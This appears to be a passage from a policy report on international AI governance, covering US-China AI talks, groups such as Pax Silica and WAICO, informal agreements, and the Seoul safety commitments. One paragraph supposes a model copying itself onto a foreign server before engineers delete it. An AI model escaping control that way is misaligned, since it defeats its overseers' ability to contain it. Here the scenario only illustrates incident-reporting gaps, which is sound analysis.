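The names differ because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and has replaced it with "super intelligence". The White House also said that both sides had agreed to use his term (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*), but the Chinese ministry kept "AI" throughout. The difference is probably one of branding, since Trump's administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. But most researchers use "superintelligence" for systems far more capable than people, and a government could exploit the ambiguity to avoid reporting an incident with an ordinary model.

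The dates are easier to reconcile. A November meeting would fit both wordings on an ordinary reading, while an October meeting would have fit only the American one and a December meeting would fit neither.

Neither government defined what counts as an incident. Christopher LaRoche objects that the two sides have no shared criteria for what to report. Berkowitz likewise found it unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other. The governments also had not said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

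The objection is serious, because a channel without criteria for what to report could add to the mistrust it was supposed to reduce. Suppose that a Chinese company's model copies itself onto a server in another country and engineers delete the copy within an hour. Chinese officials might consider the matter closed, while American officials might regard it as the kind of event the channel was for. If the Americans learned of it later, they could accuse Beijing of hiding it, and Beijing could truthfully reply that it had never agreed to report such things.

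Kyle Chan, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, suggests limited technical exchanges. Specialists could use these to compare how they classify incidents without first settling the larger political disputes. Bessent described something similar in a speech on 10 November, when he said that he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

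### Shenzhen, November 2026

Trump and Xi met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. Trump told NBC that they thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" for AI but "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). He could have meant anything from a ban on certain uses to the voluntary testing that some American companies already do. The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation.

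Bessent gave CNBC more detail about military AI the next day, but he described the understanding in two ways. He first said that, under the understanding, people would always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes", and later in the interview he gave the rule as "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Both quotations are in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a reprint of a Reuters report.

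The narrower and broader rules are quite different. Suppose a commander approves an offensive and then sends out drones that choose their own targets for a week. The commander has followed the narrower rule, because a human was involved in launching the operation. The broader rule would require a human to take part in each decision to strike.

Beijing's account confirms neither version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports Xi saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against safety risks and ensure that "AI always remains under human control". It presents this as Xi's own view and does not mention military decisions, guardrails or the incident channel. China has not denied Bessent's account, but only Washington published the military understanding from Shenzhen, whereas both governments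 had published the nuclear one from Lima. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that by 28 November neither government had explained how the military understanding would work.

It is also unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. EconoTimes still described it as due on 17 November, and by early December it was not publicly known to have happened. Officials could perhaps count the leaders' conversation in Shenzhen, because the September texts promised only an "exchange". That would be generous, since Bessent had expected the dialogue to cover testing methods in some detail.

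Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. AsiaOne expected them to discuss tariff cuts and the trade truce, and did not mention AI as a topic. The truce expires on 10 January 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*), so trade is likely to take up most of the meeting.

### How law-like the results are

On Abbott and colleagues' three dimensions, the outcomes from 2024 to 2026 all score low overall.

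| Outcome | Obligation | Precision | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | None; no published commitment | None | None |
| Lima statement, November 2024 | Low; the leaders "affirmed" a need | Moderate; covers one decision about one type of weapon, but leaves "human control" undefined | None |
| Beijing agreement, May 2026 | Low; a promise to talk | Low; no date or agenda | None |
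| Washington texts, September 2026 | Low; a promise to talk and to set up a channel | Moderate on the date, low on the channel | None |
| "Minimum guardrails", November 2026 | Very low; a remark in an interview | Very low | None |
| Humans in military decisions, November 2026 | Very low; only one side has reported it | Low; two versions | None |

None of these outcomes carries a "not legally binding" disclaimer, but the governments published separate accounts and signed no common text on AI, so it would be hard to show that they intended to create legal duties.

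The zeros for delegation are unsurprising, because neither government would let an outsider decide whether it should have reported an incident, and the channel can carry messages without outside judgment. The channel is worded more vaguely than the Lima statement, but it would change more if officials used it, because the United States was already following the Lima policy.

### Bilateral deals between allies

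The United States has gone further with its allies, also without treaties. In April 2024 the American and British governments signed a memorandum of understanding under which their AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, would run joint tests, exchange staff and share information. Later that year the two institutes jointly tested new models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release and published the results. In British practice, a memorandum of understanding records what governments intend to do and creates no legal obligation.

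The Technology Prosperity Deals, which the United States made with Britain, Japan and South Korea in September and October 2025, are also non-binding. They cover AI and other technologies such as quantum computing, and include cooperation between the countries' AI institutes. The two governments had tied the British deal to progress on a wider trade agreement, and in December 2025 the United States suspended it over trade disputes that had little to do with AI.

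The institutes' joint tests are good evidence that two governments can cooperate on advanced models without a binding text, but weaker evidence that this would work with China. Britain and the United States have shared intelligence for decades, and the companies whose models the institutes tested had agreed to take part. A Chinese institute would be asking an American company to show an unreleased model to a rival government. Bessent proposes exchanging methods, which is a much smaller request than exchanging access to models.

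### Excluded states, new leaders and chip controls

A US-China deal would leave even more states without a say than the AI initiatives the UN's Advisory Body examined. Wang Yi's call in October for the two countries to "jointly discuss globally applicable rules and standards" would strengthen this objection (Xinhua, *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts*, 2026).

Supporters reply that two states can start an arrangement that others later join. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Sedensky that the notification mechanism "sets a precedent that other countries may follow". Climate diplomacy offers some support, because a joint announcement by the United States and China in 2014 helped prepare the way for the Paris Agreement a year later. But climate negotiators already had a universal forum where they could build on that announcement.

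How much it matters that other countries are excluded depends on what the United States and China agree to. An incident channel would impose nothing on other countries, and they would benefit if it prevented a conflict. But a joint standard for releasing models would affect people everywhere. If Washington and Beijing set it at the lowest level that suited them both, other governments might struggle to hold the companies it covers to a stricter one.

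A change of leader could also end the arrangement, as it ended the Geneva talks. Asia Society attributes the talks' failure mainly to how the American side had staffed the channel. The new channel depends heavily on Trump and Xi getting on well, and Trump's term ends in January 2029. Ng reports that Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge".

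The usual answer is to have permanent officials do the work on a fixed timetable. Wang Zichen, of a Beijing think tank, sees the emphasis on working-level contacts in September as an attempt to make stability "more durable and institutionalized", according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). Godek and Elmgren would copy features of the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed safety at sea since 1998. They argue that such dialogues last when meetings are regular, the scope is narrow and both sides see some value in them.

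The maritime talks have outlived several changes of president, which supports the case for regular meetings. But China cancelled the talks in August 2022 after the Speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024. Regular meetings seem to protect a dialogue from elections better than from political crises, when an incident channel would be most useful.

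Critics also doubt that the two governments can cooperate on AI while the United States is trying to hold China back. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in overseas data centres. After the meeting, Bessent said that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks.

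Supporters reply that rivals often have reasons to prevent accidents, as the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow showed. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026) quotes David Edelman, who has taken part in unofficial talks on AI and security between Brookings and Tsinghua, describing their setting as one "not of mutual trust, but of mutual interest". Xi's response to the chip controls partly supports this, since he met Trump three days after Washington tightened them and still called for more coordination on AI safety.

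The reply is much less convincing for limits on development. When American AI executives called for tighter regulation in September, Trump dismissed fears of human extinction as a "sick conspiracy" to help China compete, ChinaTechNews.com reports. Chinese state media treated Amodei's warnings as a tactic to help the United States. Each government suspected that slowing down would benefit the other. A limit on training would raise that suspicion because it could preserve the American lead or give China time to close it, whereas a warning about an accident leaves both countries free to keep building.

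## The case for small groups of willing states

Supporters of clubs think a few states with similar aims can agree on stricter AI rules than the whole UN membership could, or than the United States and China could between themselves. These states would start without the rest and offer members something outsiders could not easily get, such as advanced chips, access to a large market or the results of safety tests. Newcomers would have to accept the rules to be admitted. The benefits would give even a government that cared little about AI safety a practical reason to join.

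*International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), by Robert Trager and colleagues, sets out one of the most detailed designs: an international organisation that would set minimum standards and certify countries instead of companies. Each government would license and supervise its own developers, and the organisation would check the quality of that supervision. Members would refuse to import goods made using AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries specialised chips. If a government supervised its developers badly, its exporters would therefore lose their foreign customers.

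The Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 set up in 1989 to combat money laundering, is a partial precedent. Its recommendations are not legally binding, but it examines how well countries follow them and publishes lists of those that fall short. Banks are warier of customers in listed countries, which makes foreign business there slower and more expensive. The task force has about 40 members, yet more than 200 countries and territories have committed to its recommendations, and some have changed their laws to get off a list.

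This is good evidence that a club can change what outsiders do, even with non-binding rules. It would be harder to repeat with AI, because banks already check their foreign customers, whereas a customs officer cannot tell whether an engineer used an uncertified country's model to design a shipment of car parts.

Chips are easier to withhold because a single Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced ones. The United States restricted sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China in October 2022, and Japan and the Netherlands added their own restrictions on equipment in 2023. Together, the three governments cut off much of China's supply of the most advanced tools. But they did not offer to sell China the tools if it adopted certain safety rules, so we can't tell whether access to chips would work as an incentive.

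Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) proposes a more openly competitive club. A coalition of democracies would secure its supply chain, keep advanced chips from its adversaries and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. This would demand much more of China than Trager's club, which China could in principle qualify for by supervising its developers well. To share in the benefits of Amodei's club, China would have to give up competing with the democracies.

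A small group, like two governments, can also share information too dangerous to circulate widely, such as a sequence of questions that gets a model to explain how to make a pathogen more dangerous.

### What four existing groups offer and require

None of the four main groups that now deal with advanced AI works like Trager's proposal. Although WAICO is open to all states, the table includes it because China designed it and only a minority of states have signed.

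| Group | What members must do | What they gain | If they do not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| G7 Hiroshima process | Encourage developers to follow a voluntary code | Public reports from developers, which outsiders can read too | No penalty |
| Network of AI safety institutes | Nothing fixed; institutes choose which joint work to do | Shared testing methods and expert contacts | No penalty |
| Pax Silica | Cooperate on supply chains, without a legal duty | Closer economic ties with the United States and one another | No set penalty |
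| WAICO, once in force | Pay an annual contribution and give notice before leaving | A say in the organisation's work; probably training and technical help | No publicly known penalty |

### The G7 Hiroshima process

The G7 leaders launched this process at their summit in Japan in May 2023. By the end of October they had agreed on guiding principles and an 11-point code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. Five months is fast for an international text of that detail, which supports the claim that like-minded states find it easier to agree. Agreement was also easier because the governments committed themselves to very little. The code is voluntary, and it says developers should test their systems for risks, publish the systems' capabilities and limitations, protect them against theft, and help people to recognise AI-generated content.

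The G7 turned to the OECD to find out who was following the code, and the OECD opened a reporting framework in February 2025. The framework is a seven-part questionnaire on subjects such as how a developer identifies risks, secures its systems and handles incidents. Twenty organisations answered in the first round, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, but not Meta or xAI. Nearly half were Japanese companies, probably because the Japanese government had actively promoted the process.

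The OECD publishes the answers without auditing them, so a developer can make brief testing sound extensive. The reports are still useful because regulators and journalists can compare what different companies say they do, and a company will find it more awkward to drop a safety practice it has described in public. In some countries a false answer might also break consumer protection law, although a national court, not the G7, would impose the penalty.

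Japan has also gathered a Friends Group of more than 50 countries that support the process. Countries can join without first applying the code at home. The group has spread awareness of the code, but it lacks the feature that Trager and others consider most important in a club, a requirement that newcomers change something before they join.

### The network of AI safety institutes

AI safety institutes have had their own group, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, since they met in San Francisco in November 2024. The founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, dropping the word "safety". The Trump administration had done the same six months earlier when it renamed the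 American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

The members have worked together mainly by testing the same models and comparing results. In their first exercise, they tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B for general academic knowledge, performance in several languages, and "closed-domain hallucination", which is when a model adds false claims to a summary of a document it was given. They found that minor differences in method could change the results. In a later exercise, they tested AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, for problems such as leaking sensitive information.

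A club with testing rules would depend on a common testing method. Suppose that Canada and Singapore both forbid the release of models that score above a certain level on a test of hacking ability. If Canadian testers give a model ten attempts at each task and Singaporean testers give it one, the same model could be forbidden in Canada and allowed in Singapore. With a common method, each country could accept the other's result, and a developer would need to have its model tested only once. This would be a benefit of membership, but the network does not offer it yet.

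The network cannot easily keep its current benefits from outsiders, because its members publish reports on their joint exercises. An institute that skips an exercise loses only some experience. Access to models before release would be the most valuable benefit, but the members have less of it to share. Companies have granted that access to the American and British institutes through separate voluntary agreements, and the network has no power to extend it to Kenya or France.

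### Pax Silica

Pax Silica's members have far more to offer one another. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, Dutch and Japanese companies make much of the equipment used to manufacture them, and South Korean companies produce most of the high-speed memory the chips need. The signatories of the December 2025 declaration intend to cooperate along the whole supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and AI models. They also intend to invest jointly and protect sensitive technology from governments they distrust.

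The group therefore has the kind of benefit that Trager and his colleagues wanted to use as an incentive, but it has no safety rules to attach to that benefit. Signatories do not have to test models, report incidents or forbid any dangerous use of AI.

Joining does not guarantee a supply of chips either. The US Commerce Department decides under American law who may buy advanced American chips. It authorised a large sale to the Emirati company G42 in November 2025, the month before Pax Silica began and about two months before the United Arab Emirates signed the declaration. The department could refuse further licences to any country that passed restricted chips to China, whether or not that country had signed.

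Washington could link the two by giving members easier access to chips and requiring them to meet safety standards in return. Pax Silica would then look much more like Trager's club, except that one government would judge everyone's compliance, including its own. The Trump administration is unlikely to do this, since it opposes strong AI regulation at home. A later administration might find the group a convenient place to start, because its members would already be used to cooperating on exports and investment.

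### The World AI Cooperation Organization

WAICO is the only one of the four groups based on a treaty. Twenty-nine states, including 10 African and 12 Asian countries, signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026 (AsiaOne, *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body*, 2026). Eight more signed on 30 and 31 July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026).

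The agreement will take effect once a third state ratifies it, but it appears to create an organisation without regulating what its members do with AI. The firmest duties Magliveras identified, the annual contribution and the notice period, concern membership. A government could fulfil both and still let a company release a dangerous model without testing it.

Official descriptions of the agreement support the same conclusion. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter and promotes cooperation on AI and its global governance. The RCC, a group of communications authorities from former Soviet states, lists the organisation's main functions as harmonising technical standards, ensuring that systems can work together and supporting open-source AI (RCC, *World Artificial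 Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established*, 2026). These are tasks for the organisation, and a state would not break the agreement merely by using a different standard.

Military AI seems to be outside the organization's scope. The Kazakh government published a draft of the agreement for public comment, under which members would cooperate on AI "for civilian purposes only", as Orda.kz's *Kazakhstan May Become Founding Member of New International AI Organization* reported. The comment period ran until 15 July, the day before a Kazakh minister signed the agreement in Shanghai, so public comments can have had little effect on the text.

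Neither the Chinese ministry nor the RCC explains how members will vote or what will happen to a member that breaks the agreement. The voting rule will matter if WAICO begins to write standards. If each member had one vote and the majority decided, the other members could outvote China. If decisions required consensus, any member, from China to Togo, could block a standard.

Most members probably joined for practical help. Guo Jiakun, a spokesperson for China's foreign ministry, said on 9 November that WAICO would focus on practical cooperation and capacity-building for countries of the Global South, Xinhua reported. In July, Xi had pledged 5,000 places on AI training courses over five years, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026), but he offered them to developing countries in general, not specifically to WAICO's members.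 Even if the other 37 founding members received every place, each would get only about 27 a year. That could help a small regulator substantially, but it would not relieve a shortage of computing power.

WAICO could still affect how companies build AI. If it produced a standard for testing models, members could write it into national law or require it in government contracts, making it binding on the companies concerned. China, as host and founder, would be well placed to influence such standards. TNW quotes an Asian diplomat as saying that Beijing has been "making inroads" in Southeast Asia through capacity-building and presents itself as a voice for developing countries (TNW, *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026).

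### Rival blocs and overlapping members

The main objection to clubs is that each will encourage another to form. If the United States gathers its partners in one group and China does the same, the two groups could become blocs with incompatible rules. Universal agreement would then be harder to reach than if neither group had existed, because governments and companies would have invested in their own bloc's rules.

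Part of the danger is commercial. Suppose Pax Silica's members bought AI products only from suppliers that used no Chinese models, while WAICO promoted standards based on Chinese open-source models. An Indonesian company that had built hospital software on a Chinese model could no longer sell it in Japan. It would have to maintain two versions or choose a market. After a few years of this, adopting a common standard would force many companies in at least one bloc to rebuild their products.

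The harm to safety could be greater. Testers in one bloc might not warn those in the other about a dangerous flaw, and each bloc might relax its own rules for fear of falling behind. Amodei's proposal carries more of this risk than Trager's because a weaker rival is one of its aims.

There are already some signs of a division. No G7 country was among the 37 states that signed the WAICO agreement in July, and TNW reports that analysts see the organisation as a body for developing countries outside Western frameworks such as the EU's AI Act. At the UN Dialogue that month, American officials argued that heavy regulation would stifle breakthroughs, while Chinese officials presented their country's cheap open-source models as a public good.

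Defenders of clubs point out that many states belong to groups on both sides. Qatar signed Pax Silica's declaration in January 2026 and was among WAICO's first signatories, along with Brazil and Egypt (kt.kz, *Kazakhstan Becomes Founding Member of Global AI Cooperation Organization*, 2026). Brazil and Egypt had earlier endorsed the OECD's AI principles. Georgia has signed both the WAICO agreement and the Council of Europe's AI convention. Kazakhstan's AI minister, Zhaslan Madiyev, signed the WAICO agreement in Shanghai and also signed a joint statement in Washington on the AI Opportunity Partnership, which favours "pro-innovation regulation" (Government of Kazakhstan, *Kazakhstan Joins the AI Opportunity Partnership*).

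States that belong to both groups have a reason to keep the rules compatible. Kazakhstan would not want its companies to have to report the same incident on two forms or test a product twice, so its officials could press both groups to use the same definitions. These officials could also carry ideas between the groups when American and Chinese officials were not talking.

Mobile phones are an encouraging precedent. In the 1990s most European networks used the GSM standard, while several large American ones used CDMA, and many handsets worked with only one of them. Standards bodies from Europe, Asia and North America began to form a joint project in 1998, and American, Chinese and European companies now build 5G networks to the same basic specifications. However, the companies had a strong commercial motive, because a single standard gave them all a larger market. AI safety tests cost developers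 money, and passing them brings no extra customers unless governments or buyers require it.

The overlap in membership is also weaker evidence than it looks, because countries like Kazakhstan and Qatar can easily belong to both groups while neither requires much of its members. If Pax Silica required its members to remove Chinese equipment from their data centres, or WAICO required its members to adopt Chinese standards, some of these governments would have to choose. The requirements that would make a club effective are therefore the most likely to reduce the overlap.

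Whether a group's demands force countries to choose between American and Chinese suppliers depends on what the demands are. A rule that members must test models for dangerous capabilities would not force that choice, as long as suppliers from both countries could take the test, but a rule about whose chips or models a country may buy would force it immediately. Of the four groups, the network of institutes is the best placed to develop a testing rule without creating a bloc. It could begin by inviting the China AI Safety and Development Association, which Chinese institutions set up in 2025 as a counterpart to the foreign institutes, to run the same test on a publicly available model and compare results.

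## The case for national law and voluntary cooperation instead of treaties

Opponents of AI treaties include people who want almost no regulation and people who want a fair amount of it. They agree that any binding rules should come from national legislatures and that cooperation between countries should stay voluntary. The Trump administration is the most powerful supporter of this view, and it also wants few binding rules at home. Some scholars hold the view because they think technology changes faster than law can follow. Gary Marchant, an American law professor, calls this the "pacing problem" and favours codes and standards that their authors can revise quickly.

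### American opposition to international rules

At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry just as it was taking off, and the United States declined to sign the summit's declaration. That September, White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that his government rejected all attempts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* reports that the United States argued countries should keep control over their own AI policies. Kratsios repeated the rejection in New Delhi in February 2026, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026).

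Trump took the same line in Shenzhen in November, but accounts of his wording differ. CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit ahead of rare joint meeting* (2026) reports that he promised to block "globalist regulation" of AI. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which relies on the White House press pool, gives the phrase as "robust regulation". The first phrase covers only international rules, while the second also covers strong national ones and fits his record better. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September he said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail.

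The administration accepts some forms of cooperation. It founded Pax Silica, signed technology deals with allies and agreed to an incident channel with China. None of these gives an outside body authority over the United States.

The US government has also used national law against a developer when it became alarmed about a model. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by a Washington think tank, reports that after Anthropic gave a limited group access to its Mythos model in April 2026, the White House considered requiring government review of the most capable models before release. The order it issued in June made the review voluntary, but on 12 June it used export controls to block access to Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable, for non-US citizens. No treaty body could have acted so fast, but the foreigners who lost access had no say in the decision. Supporters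 of a UN approach make the same complaint about AI governance generally.

### Why states choose informal agreements

Governments preferred informal deals long before AI. Charles Lipson's *Why are some international agreements informal?* (1991) explains that such deals avoid a formal, visible pledge and the political obstacles to ratification. Governments can also reach them quickly and quietly, and can change or abandon them later. The United States and the Soviet Union used one to settle even a major dispute, the Cuban missile crisis. Part of that deal, the removal of American missiles from Turkey, was secret, so President Kennedy could hardly have sent it to the Senate as a treaty.

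Abbott and Snidal also argue that binding law limits a state's freedom to decide for itself, most of all when an outside body interprets the rules. In a new field, states find it hard to predict how a rule will work, so they fear locking themselves into a bad one. Softer arrangements let them try a rule and adjust it. Abbott and Snidal think these arrangements may suit states better permanently in some fields, rather than serving only as a step towards hard law.

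Voluntary commitments are less credible than treaties because a state stakes more of its reputation on keeping a treaty. Andrew Guzman, an American legal scholar, finds it puzzling that states weaken their promises further when international law already has so few ways to enforce them. He explains it by comparing treaties with contracts. A company that breaks a contract pays damages to the other party, whereas a state that breaks a treaty loses reputation, which does the other party little good. Two states that expect an occasional breach may therefore both prefer a weaker promise, which does less damage to their reputations when broken.

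Lipson's notes describe how this worked for nuclear weapons. American and Soviet leaders signed the SALT II treaty in 1979, but the United States never ratified it. In 1981 the State Department said the United States "would not undercut" the treaty if the Soviet Union showed the same restraint. The policy survived for several years, although President Reagan kept criticising the treaty and by 1984 was accusing Moscow of violations. In 1986 the United States deliberately exceeded one of the treaty's limits. The informal arrangement restrained both countries for a time without a Senate vote, but it was also easy to leave.

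Vague informal deals can also create a false impression of agreement. In 1972 Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed a statement of basic principles for relations between their countries. The political scientist Alexander George later called it a "pseudoagreement" because it wrongly suggested that Washington accepted Moscow's view of peaceful coexistence. The "minimum guardrails" that Trump and Xi discussed without defining could mislead in the same way.

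### Amendment, cheating, capture and learning

Opponents of AI treaties make four main arguments. The first is that treaties are slow to amend. Parties to the Kyoto Protocol on climate change adopted new emissions targets for 2013 to 2020 in December 2012, but the amendment took effect only on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period it covered. A computing threshold written into a treaty in 2023 might have been out of date before the treaty entered into force.

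Negotiators can avoid some of this delay by writing treaties that are easier to update. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, for example, lets its parties tighten existing controls without ratifying them again. Domestic laws can also be slow to change. California's law covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) notes that this threshold would miss what were then DeepSeek's latest models, although US government tests had found them far easier to hijack than comparable OpenAI and Anthropic models. A state agency must review the threshold every year from 2027, but legislators would still have to vote to change it.

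Another argument against treaties is that rivals may cheat. In the 1970s the Soviet Union joined the treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. An American government might fear that its own companies would obey an AI treaty, because courts and journalists watch them, while Chinese companies would not. But a rival can break an informal promise just as secretly, so the risk of cheating is a stronger reason to improve verification or promise less than to choose voluntary agreements.

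Critics fear that an international body will be captured, meaning that it will come to serve a particular government. They often cite the ITU, whose Chinese secretary-general from 2015 to 2022 publicly defended the Chinese company Huawei. The risk of capture is a good reason not to give such a body power over AI developers, but it is a weaker objection to the UN's new panel and Dialogue, which cannot order anyone to do anything. National legislatures can also be captured, usually by companies. CSIS found that legislators removed compulsory outside evaluation from both California's and New York's bills, in New York after fierce opposition.

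The most persuasive argument is that voluntary agreements let governments and companies learn. Nobody in 2023 knew which safety tests would work, and a treaty written then might have required the wrong ones. Under voluntary agreements, companies could try different methods, and legislators could later require the ones that worked. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, another Washington think tank, applies similar reasoning to national law, calling compulsory transparency "the right starting point" because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. The best available test of this argument is what happened to a set of promises that companies made in Seoul.

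### The Seoul commitments and the companies' frameworks

On 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to assess severe risks from their models, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and explain how they would stay below them. If they could not stay below the thresholds, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Each company also promised to publish a safety framework covering these steps before the Paris summit in February 2025.

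The idea of a framework came from the companies. Anthropic published one in September 2023, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind released its own four days before the Seoul announcement. The Seoul commitments then spread the practice to other companies. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published frameworks in the days before the Paris summit, which is good evidence that the deadline influenced them.

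*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) assessed the 12 frameworks that Seoul signatories had published. It listed six other signatories that had published none: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. The researchers, from the nonprofit SaferAI, scored each framework from 0 to 100% on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered four equally weighted areas: how a company identifies risks, analyses them, reduces them and organises its own oversight. Two other researchers reviewed every score.

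| Company | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% |
| OpenAI | 33% |
| G42 | 24% |
| Meta | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% |
| Microsoft, Amazon | 18% each |
| xAI, NVIDIA | 16% each |
| Magic | 11% |
| Naver | 10% |
| Cohere | 8% |

The study measures what companies wrote, not what they did, against a benchmark much more demanding than the Seoul text. The median score of 18% therefore does not mean that a company broke 82% of its promises, and a careful company that publishes little would score badly. The paper discloses that SaferAI had helped G42 write its framework. Rankings also depend on the method. Another assessment, AI Lab Watch, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

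The Seoul signatories had promised thresholds, but every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, often because it used words like "severe" without a way to measure them. Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions like pausing development. xAI promised to share evaluation results and then released Grok 4 without the usual report on the model. An earlier draft of xAI's framework had specific thresholds, which the final version left out. Grok 4 exceeded the draft's thresholds on hacking tests.

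There is also evidence that companies can learn from one another. A company that adopted the best practice of any competitor on every criterion would have scored 54%, three times the median, so each had something to copy. But companies can also weaken their frameworks. Stelling and colleagues found revisions that made commitments less specific without a clear justification. In February 2026, after their assessment, Anthropic issued a new version of its framework that weakened its promise to pause training when its safeguards were inadequate.

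The Midas Project, an American watchdog group, grades companies on the Seoul commitments. CSIS reports that it gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers C or worse. Companies scored better on an earlier set of promises that 16 of them made to the White House in 2023 and 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) gave at least 66% to all six companies that belonged to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that publishes guidance on meeting such commitments. The scales differ, so comparing the scores reveals little about which promises companies took more seriously.

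### California, New York and the European code

Three later texts closely resemble the Seoul commitments. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, and New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, apply to the largest developers. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but developers can follow it to demonstrate compliance with the AI Act.

| Subject | Seoul commitments | SB 53 | RAISE Act, final text | EU code |
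|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Publish one | Write, follow and publish one | Write, follow and publish one | Write one and send it to the EU's AI Office; publish a summary where necessary |
| Thresholds | Say when a severe risk becomes intolerable | Describe thresholds for catastrophic risk | Describe thresholds for catastrophic risk | Set criteria for acceptable risk |
| If the risk stays too high | Do not develop or deploy | No express ban | No express ban | Do not proceed |
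| Outside evaluation | Explain what part outsiders play, if any | Disclose whether the developer used it | Disclose whether the developer used it | Required, with exceptions |
| Incident reports | None | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Within 72 hours, or 24 if lives are in imminent danger | Within 2 to 15 days, depending on severity |
| Protection for whistleblowers | None | Yes | No | Yes |

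The largest change is to the Seoul signatories' most demanding promise, which was not to build or release a model whose risks stay too high. The European code has a counterpart to this promise, but neither American law does. New York's legislature passed a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law omitted it.

In other respects the laws go further than Seoul. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted in July 2025 that the SB 53 bill would make companies publish risk assessments for models they used only internally, which no major developer then did. The final law instead requires companies to send summaries of those assessments to a state agency. Illinois has since enacted SB 315, which CSIS says makes outside evaluation compulsory.

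### Influence and resemblance

Similar clauses are weak evidence that one text led to another, because several of the texts were being drafted at the same time. California legislators introduced SB 1047, a stricter forerunner of SB 53, in February 2024, three months before the Seoul summit. The bill would have required developers to write a safety protocol. EU negotiators had agreed on the main duties in the AI Act in December 2023. Both the California bill and the EU duties would probably have existed even if nobody had signed anything in Seoul.

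The documents support some of the links. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and asked a group of experts for advice. Their response, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), proposed principles of "trust but verify" without endorsing any bill. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) then wrote that SB 53 "seeks to implement the report's recommendations". The law's findings state that major developers had already adopted published frameworks voluntarily. Brookings likewise judges that much of the law requires practices those companies already claimed to follow. The influence of the companies' frameworks on SB 53 is therefore well documented. Seoul's influence is less direct, since it came mainly through the companies that wrote frameworks because of it.

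The link between California's law and New York's is also fairly clear. New York's legislature passed its bill before California's became law, but the final version adopted California's test for which developers to cover. The New Republic's *Risk Assessment* describes the California law as "replicated in New York".

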